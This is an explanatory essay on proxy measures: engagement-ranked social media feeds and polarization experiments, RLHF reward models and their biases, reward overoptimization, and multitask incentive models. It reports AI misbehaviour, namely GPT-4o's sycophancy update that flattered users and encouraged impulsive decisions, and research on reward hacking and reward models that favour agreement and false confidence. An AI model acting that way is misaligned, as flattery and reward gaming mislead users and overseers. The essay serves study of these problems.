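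Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists shared his concern and wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

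These memos are good evidence of what staff believed and told their managers, but weaker evidence of how much anger the change caused. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that stories on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab acknowledged that such stories might have risen without the change.

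Staff also examined a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a person's feed if the system predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further down the chain of shares. In early tests, reducing this component for health and civic posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Under that condition, Facebook would reduce false posts only if doing so lowered engagement very little.

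Facebook gave emoji reactions extra weight even before the 2018 change. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the ranking treated every emoji reaction, including "angry", as worth five likes. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction, which was zero by October 2021. A Cato Institute commentary defends the original weight by arguing that an emoji is a stronger sign of interest than a like because people use emojis less often. It adds that people chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". That ratio holds across the platform as a whole, but it matters little for a post that angers most of the people who respond to it.

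Giving the angry reaction no weight may not change the order of posts either. If five out of six emoji reactions to the article in the example are angry, the change lowers its score from 1.40 to 1.15, still above the photo's 0.80. If Facebook also cut the weight of a comment from 30 to 10, the photo would come first, with 0.60 to the article's 0.55.

Facebook publicly denied that its ranking was the source of political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021, however, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects like politics, the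 disadvantages of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits, which agreed with much of what the data scientists had written.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The leaked documents describe one company's own research. Milli and colleagues studied Twitter independently in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then read all of these tweets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

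The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Both sets of tweets reflected whom the users followed, so the users' choice of accounts cannot easily explain the gap.

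Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging 20 tweets one by one is unlike scrolling through a feed. The audit is still good evidence that engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets these people wanted.

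### Impulse and considered judgement

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that actions reveal preferences better than words do. A user may say in a survey that she wants long articles about pensions, but if she always scrolls past them, her behaviour suggests otherwise. Google reasoned this way about YouTube, claiming that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found" (quoted in Thomas, 2019, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*). In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

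Thomas answers that clicks are only a proxy for what people like, and that companies collect them in environments designed to be addictive. She cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's comparison to an automated school cafeteria that keeps serving children sweet, fatty and salty food because they keep eating it. The record of what they eat is accurate, but it doesn't show what they would choose with better options or more thought.

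This objection is strong only where impulse and considered judgement differ. In the Twitter audit, they differed for political tweets, but across all tweets the ranked feed did slightly better than the chronological feed on both. People's choice of feed might be better evidence, because it is one decision about many future posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began in 2023. But the ranked feed was the default, so many of the other 76% may never have made a choice.

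### Ranking by survey answers

If users' considered judgement matters more, a platform could ask them which posts they value and rank posts by their answers. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse, and later surveys contributed to its decision to show less political content. But a company can ask about only a tiny fraction of posts. It would have to rank the rest by predicting each user's answers, and those predictions would be the new proxy.

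Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking. However, nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on her political opponents remained about as common, and she saw fewer tweets from those opponents.

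A user may sincerely prefer a feed with more tweets from her own side, even if it leaves her knowing less about people she disagrees with. When the researchers broke ties between tweets by favouring those without hostility towards opponents, the feed contained much less of that hostility without showing more tweets from the user's own side. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and nobody used the resulting feed, so the study can't show how people would respond over time.

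### Experiments on political hostility

Several experiments have tested whether altering a feed changes affective polarization, meaning dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Platform and period | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization | Effect on use |
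|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020, three months | Newest posts first | None detected | Large fall in time spent |
| X, 2023, seven weeks | Ranking switched on or off | None detected | Engagement rose when switched on |
| X, 2024, one week | Hostile political posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Little or no fall |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25, up to six months | Five rankings meant to reduce division or inform users | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Fell on Facebook and Reddit, rose on X |

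Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, collaborated on the 2020 experiment. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also contained fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. The extra political posts might have offset any benefit from greater civility, so the result does not show that hostile posts are harmless.

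The effects may also have been too small to detect. The economist Tom Cunningham notes on his website, tecunningham (2023), that the 2020 experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. The experiments changed individual people's feeds but not their friends' feeds, and most participants answered the questions after about six weeks. So he guesses that the effect of social media on the whole country could be 10 or 20 times larger than the effect in the experiments. An undetected effect of 0.03 would then correspond to a national effect of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise in American polarization of about 1.1 over 40 years.

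Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization, because polarization was rising for 20 years before social media existed and grew fastest among people who used the internet least. He also points to a companion experiment that removed reshares, which Facebook's staff had blamed for spreading misinformation. Removing them had no detectable effect on polarization, but users knew less about the news.

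Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason why turning off a ranking may have little effect. Among their 4,965 participants, people who moved from the chronological feed to X's ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved the other way did not change back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the ranking stopped. The study found no effect on affective polarization. "Harm" can mean different things in this debate, and a conservative user might not regard the political shift as harm.

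In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile political posts, which they defined as posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. They moved these posts lower in the feeds of one group of X users and showed more of them to another group. Compared with users whose feeds had not changed, the first group became warmer towards the other party and the second became about 2.5 degrees cooler. The preprint reported no significant change in engagement. According to The Decoder, participants with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

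This experiment shows that seeing hostile posts can increase dislike of the other party, at least briefly, but not that engagement ranking favours such posts. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general drew more than non-political ones. This result fits poorly with the Twitter audit, in which the ranking selected more hostile tweets.

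*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the re-ranking experiments, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users and found that they reduced polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The 2020 experiments would probably have missed an effect that small, so the two results may not conflict. The evidence for the effect is also modest. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if these were independent and the rankings did nothing, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result this strong. However, estimated polarization was lower under all five rankings, and three of the ten outcomes changed significantly.

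One of those three was users' experience of the platforms, which got slightly worse. Adding posts from credible news sources produced the largest fall in polarization, 0.044 standard deviations, but also one of the clearest declines in experience. A company would have to decide how much user annoyance and lost advertising time to accept for that reduction.

### Ranking by agreement across divides

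One of the five rankings favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this "diverse approval". In its simplest version, a post's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans approve of one post, while 55% and 50% approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval (55% against 52.5%), but the second has the higher diverse approval score (50% against 20%).

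X uses a more elaborate method in Community Notes, where users write notes to add context to posts and rate one another's notes. Roughly, the system fits this equation to the ratings:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's side × note's side)

The last term accounts for ratings that people give because a note favours their own side. X publishes a note only if its general helpfulness is high enough, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree with each other.

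In the feed experiment, Stray and colleagues used a language model's predictions of which posts an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find valuable, interesting and engaging as the new proxy, rather than collecting approval from people in both parties. The ranking based on these predictions had an estimated effect of reducing polarization, but the effect was not statistically significant. This ranking was also the only one of the five that appeared to reduce time spent on X. The two rankings that significantly reduced polarization added news or moved hostile posts down while raising constructive ones.

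Diverse approval also depends on which groups the designers choose. A post about disabled people's access to polling stations may matter a lot to a small group but not interest most Democrats or Republicans. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tests an additional rule for choosing comments, called justified representation. If a feed has ten places and at least a tenth of users all approve of the same comment, the feed must include something that at least one of them approves of. This rule protects some minority views, but it doesn't guarantee anything to a group smaller than a tenth of users.

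## Reward scores for chatbots

Chatbot companies use scores to change what a chatbot writes, whereas social media companies use them to choose among posts that people have already written. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that predicts text, and its developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reduces those judgements to a single number for each answer.

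### From choices between answers to a score

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark out of 100, so developers collect comparisons:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person, known as a rater, picks the better one.
3. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and produces one number.
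4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To train the reward model, developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%, whatever the scores themselves are.

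For each choice in the data, the reward model assigns a probability to the answer the rater picked. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 73% gives a penalty of 0.31, and 27% gives 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as possible.

The difference in reward between two answers therefore measures how consistently raters choose one over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. An answer that corrects a spelling mistake may win nearly every comparison and score much higher than one that doesn't. Adding a warning that saves one user in ten from a serious loss may not raise an answer's score if the other nine find it tiresome.

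### The values inside the score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A helpful answer deals with his figures, and if they suggest the plan will probably fail, an honest answer says so. The answer should also avoid harm, perhaps by warning him not to borrow against his house, and its tone should not humiliate him. A rater comparing two such answers has to weigh all of this at once, and the data contain only her choice, without her reasons.

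Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how the mixture of data can set the balance between values. They used a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and on ordinary questions:

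| Comparisons used in training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Avoiding harm only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained only on harm comparisons was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. That rate resulted from mixing the two kinds in roughly equal numbers, not from anyone deciding it was acceptable, and a different mixture would probably have changed it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that developers often trade helpfulness against harm implicitly in this way.

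### When raters disagree

Raters also disagree. Suppose 100 people judge three answers to a question. Sixty rank A first, B second and C last, while 40 rank B first, C second and A last. A 60% majority prefers A to both B and C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning will nevertheless put B first. With unlimited data, and pairs of answers drawn at random, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer:

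| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 raters | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 raters | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives B a score 0.31 above A's and C a score 1.24 below A's. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A single score for each answer cannot reproduce these votes. B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C. If the chatbot had never written C, A would have won 60 votes to 40. The answer that training encourages can therefore depend on which bad answers the raters happened to see.

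Choosing B is not obviously a mistake, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. A committee looking for a compromise might choose B too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the result among the known faults of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. The paper also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write endless variations on an answer and changes while developers collect the data.

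A more serious problem is that comparisons do not record how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and asks them whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the students are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading irrelevant advice, while the other 20% gain ten points, the average student gains 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They show, however, that RLHF's ranking by reward matches the ranking by average benefit when disagreement is only random error of the same kind for every answer.

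Raters can also gain by lying, as voters can under Borda count. If 21 of the 60 people who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 119 and A would win. They would have to guess how others will vote, and paid raters working alone may have little reason to do that. An organised group of users who want to change a chatbot's politics has more reason to try.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

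In the best-known failure of a chatbot's reward, the feedback came from ordinary users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company combines several reward signals when it trains its models. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up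 and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though neither answer's scores on the two signals have changed.

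The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the training had, so it could miss the same problems. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial, and released the update.

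By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the figures look good.

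Both accounts come from OpenAI, whose own judgement was in question, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar problem in the wider evidence. Studies had found that some kinds of sycophancy grow after training on human preferences, but most were observational and could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

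That paper also offers a mechanism, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises. Before this training, some of a chatbot's answers agree with the user more than others. If the answers that agree more tend to get higher rewards, training will increase agreement, even if every rater prefers truth to flattery in most cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that raters who work under the same strain may come to make the same mistakes, and that a developer who checks quality by measuring how often raters agree with each other would not notice.

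### Raising the score too far

A reward model can be accurate on the answers in its training data and still mislead developers once a chatbot learns to score highly on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a chatbot's answers for higher scores on the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

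One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, a simple formula fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, and α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ (2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that, the answers are worse than they were at the start. The researchers fitted the formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

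The fall in the gold score suggests that some answers earned a high reward through features that made them worse. Random error in the reward model does not easily explain it. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus ordinary independent noise, the gold score would lag further and further behind as the reward rose, but it would keep rising.

These experiments used models from the period of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so their exact curves are now mainly of historical interest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models to see how much additional data helps. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At exactly that rate, 300,000 comparisons would give a gain only about 40% larger than 600 would. Their theory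 also implies that the distance the chatbot can safely move from the original, in the usual measure of divergence, grows with the logarithm itself, so doubling that distance can take a million comparisons instead of a thousand.

A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people. A group of real raters who disagree has no single gold score, and more comparisons from them would not create one.

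### What current reward models get wrong

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led a public ranking at the time. They took questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest and added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, with the top-ranked model doing so 31% of the time.

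All five reward models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were stated with uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer made the reward models much more likely to score a confident wrong answer above it. Training a chatbot on such scores would encourage it to sound certain when it should not.

Older reward models were known to favour long answers, and developers have tried to correct this. In tests on school mathematics, Fein and colleagues found that several newer models favoured short answers instead, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. They reduced the faults involving length and uncertainty by removing a single pattern from the reward model's internal calculations. The same technique failed for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

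*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one such fault often leads training to exploit another. Answers that are long, confident or agreeable all tend to be slightly better than average in the training data, so if writing more no longer raises a chatbot's score, training may make it more agreeable instead. Similarly, the eye clinic met its target for first appointments by delaying follow-ups.

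Fein and colleagues examined reward models but did not train chatbots on them. Their questions also had correct answers, which made mistakes easy to count but excluded most personal advice. They found that leading reward models still reward some flattery and false confidence, but they did not measure how much of either reaches users.

### Separate scores and rubrics

One response is to score each quality separately and combine the scores later with visible weights. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did this with a rubric of 329 items. They used a language model to derive the rubric from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The items include overstating certainty and helping with harmful acts. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items, because neither end of a single scale from harsh to soft would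 be clearly better.

Their experiments used 89 of the items. A language model scored each answer on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum, like the library's score. The researchers estimated starting weights by asking language models to rank answers according to the constitution. They then changed particular weights, picked the answers with the highest new scores, and trained three chatbots on those answers.

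The weights had the expected effects. Giving more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones moved the chatbots' political answers to the right, including on topics left out of the training. Giving more weight to helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful. The researchers chose prompts on which people judged the more helpful answer less safe, so the experiment shows what happens when these values conflict but doesn't measure how often they do.

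Separate scores also make some errors visible. For one of the three models, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, so the formula rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see and change this weight, whereas with an ordinary reward model they would have had to infer the problem from the chatbot's behaviour.

A rubric still needs weights, and Gaebler and colleagues say that it does not settle whose values a chatbot should reflect. A rubric can also leave things out. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on one rubric with about 90% of its weight on items that rewarded the presence of something. Longer answers satisfied more of those items, so the chatbot's answers grew longer. Gaebler and colleagues chose from a fixed set of answers, which limits how far a chatbot can exploit such gaps. They do not know how their rubric would perform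 under heavier training.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to adding scores together, because a high score for helpfulness can outweigh a serious violation. Suppose someone asks for code to test a security flaw. A working attack program scores 10 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. An answer that explains the flaw and asks whether the user has permission to test the system scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the attack program gets the higher total, 12 to 11.

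Different weights would fix that case, but for some sets of answers no weights will give the balanced one the highest score. If one answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both, then with equal weights the third totals 8 and the other two total 10 each. Any change in the weights helps one of the extreme answers.

Bao and colleagues recommend firm limits for the most serious matters, such as rejecting any answer that scores below 4 for safety. Helpfulness then can't make up for a violation, but someone has to choose the threshold. An answer that scores 3.9 is unacceptable however useful it is, much as an ambulance that arrived just after eight minutes counted as a failure.

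Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for cases where nobody recorded which value each rater had in mind. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer and ranks answers by a point near the bottom of the range. An answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another then ranks low. In their tests with mixed data, the two versions scored the harmful answer higher in 20.3% and 13.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Both versions lost about two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking by the worst likely score also weighs values, because it gives the most weight to whichever standard an answer fails.

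### Written principles

A company can also write down its principles and ask people or language models to apply them with judgement. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both work partly this way. Unlike a list of weights, prose can explain why a rule exists and how to recognise an exception. A human or automated judge can also take the conversation into account, since a blunt answer may be right for an engineer checking a bridge design but wrong for a child sharing a poem.

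The weighing then happens inside the judge's decision, where it is hard to inspect. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank answers according to the same constitution, then estimated the weights that best explained each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for one model, close to zero for another and negative for the third. Each model also scored the answers on the rubric itself, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. But the result suggests that a clear sentence against flattery does not determine how much flattery counts when an agreeable answer is better in other ways.

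GPT-4o shows a different gap between principles and rewards. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, and the testers who felt uneasy about the update knew the document well. But a reward signal and a user trial, which both produced numbers, outweighed the principle. OpenAI concluded that it needed to state its goals and also have strong tests of whether its models follow them. Such tests are useful, but each one is a new proxy for those goals.

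### Pluralistic alignment

Both rubrics and written principles normally produce one pattern of behaviour for everyone. OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o episode that a single default personality could not suit every user, and said it would let people choose among several. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a chatbot could represent different values:

- An Overton-pluralistic chatbot presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
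- A steerable chatbot answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to, such as that of a religious tradition.
- A distributionally pluralistic chatbot gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

All three kinds of pluralistic chatbot would preserve the disagreement among the 100 raters in the example, which a single reward would hide. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would present both A and B, and perhaps C. A steerable one would give A to users who share the majority's outlook and B to the others. A distributionally pluralistic one would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, which suits a researcher simulating an opinion survey better than a person who wants advice.

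Each also requires a decision about limits. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a generous definition can make a fringe view look as well supported as a mainstream one. For a steerable chatbot, someone has to decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude hate speech, but a user who asks for constant praise is a harder case because his choice conflicts with what OpenAI considers good for him. For a chatbot that copies a population's answers, someone has to choose the population, which is difficult for ChatGPT because it has users in every country. Such a chatbot would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

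To compare whole chatbots, Sorensen and colleagues suggest publishing a separate result for each value. A buyer who needs one ranking would combine the results with an explicit formula, which they call a commensurating function. A hospital and a games company could then weight the same results differently, though each would still have to choose its own weights.

Pluralistic methods work best where a chatbot can describe several views or let the user choose one. For example, a chatbot can explain the arguments for and against publishing code that exploits a security flaw. But if a user asks for the code, the chatbot must either supply it or refuse, and an answer that tried to represent both positions would supply the code.

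## When pursuing a partial measure makes things worse

Hospital targets, school rankings and chatbot rewards all leave out things that people value, but their effects have differed. England's four-hour limit on emergency department waits seems to have saved lives, whereas some patients at an eye clinic lost their sight because of a target for first appointments. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study when pursuing a proxy lowers overall value. Most of this work assumes that there is such a thing as overall value.

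"Lower" here can mean worse than the best result achievable with the same resources, or worse than before anyone pursued the proxy. A council might reasonably keep a library loan target that only falls short of the ideal, but it should drop the target if the library was better before.

### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure, and preferred a fixed salary.

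In the model, a teacher divides her effort between tested and untested skills. The school sees only the test score, and pays her a salary plus a reward of α for each unit of effort that appears in the score. She is willing to do some teaching of both kinds without a reward. The best α follows in four steps:

1. The teacher puts more effort into tested skills until one more unit would cost her α in tiredness. Nobody rewards her for the untested skills, so she works on them only until more effort would become a burden.
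2. If the two tasks compete for her energy, each extra unit of effort on tested skills leads her to cut her effort on the untested ones by k units.
3. One more unit of effort is worth B₁ to the school if she spends it on tested skills and B₂ if she spends it on untested ones. The shift therefore gains the school B₁ − k × B₂.
4. The shift costs the teacher α, so the school should raise the reward until the cost equals the gain:

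α = B₁ − k × B₂

Suppose B₁ is 10 and k is 0.5. If B₂ is 8, the best reward is 6. If B₂ is 20, the best reward is zero, even though the tested skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If B₂ is higher still, the formula gives a negative reward. A school that penalised good scores would encourage teachers to lower them, so in practice the best it can do is pay a fixed salary.

Teaching grammar may also make it easier to teach good writing. In that case k is negative, and the school should reward test scores more than it would if grammar were all that mattered. With a k of −0.5 and a B₂ of 8, the best reward is 14. Chance also affects test scores, and a teacher who dislikes uncertain pay will want compensation for the risk, which moves the best reward closer to zero.

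Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more extreme result for a builder renovating a house. The owner wants the work finished on time, which is easy to check, and done with care and good advice, which are hard to check. They assume that an hour of either kind of work tires the builder equally, and that a job done with no care is worthless. For a fixed fee, he will work for as long as he finds it pleasant and divide his time as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, he will spend all his hours on that and none on care, which makes the job worthless, so the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial building contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

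The eye clinic fits this model closely, because the same staff could see either a new patient or a returning one. But the argument for fixed pay fails if people do nothing without a reward. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) analyse a related model in which agents concentrate too much on some tasks. They find that the best incentive schemes are generally fragile to small changes in conditions.

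Employers can also divide the work between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best division puts the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the rest in another, with weak ones. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative work. This protects the creative work only if the school doesn't later cut the second teacher's hours to raise test scores.

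In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems. They assume training leaves a system guided partly by its score and partly by what its designers want, and prove that it will then put less than the ideal effort into any quality the score omits.

The loss from scoring only one quality can be small. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system gives the unscored quality half the weight of the scored one. The system will spend 80% of its effort on the scored quality, but total value will be only 5% below the best possible. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as systems use more tools, because designers also have to check how the tools work together. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 20 tools make 190, while budgets for checking probably grow more slowly.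 Their forecast assumes that a steady share of the pairs need separate checks.

### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a machine that pursues only its proxy, unlike the teacher and the builder, who care a little about things nobody rewards. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses up a shared resource, and each has a minimum level. The person gives the machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

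Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement quality. With invented starting values, its progress might look like this:

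| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves things, because it gives up some diversity and well-being while both are plentiful. It then reaches the best possible result but continues past it, because the proxy is still rising.

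Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the process has settled and diversity is still above its minimum. The system could reduce diversity slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything people value competes for one limited resource. American wetland trading comes close to meeting this assumption when developers replace every lost acre of one habitat with an acre of a cheaper habitat. The four-hour limit in English hospitals fits the assumption less well, because quicker treatment seems to have improved survival.

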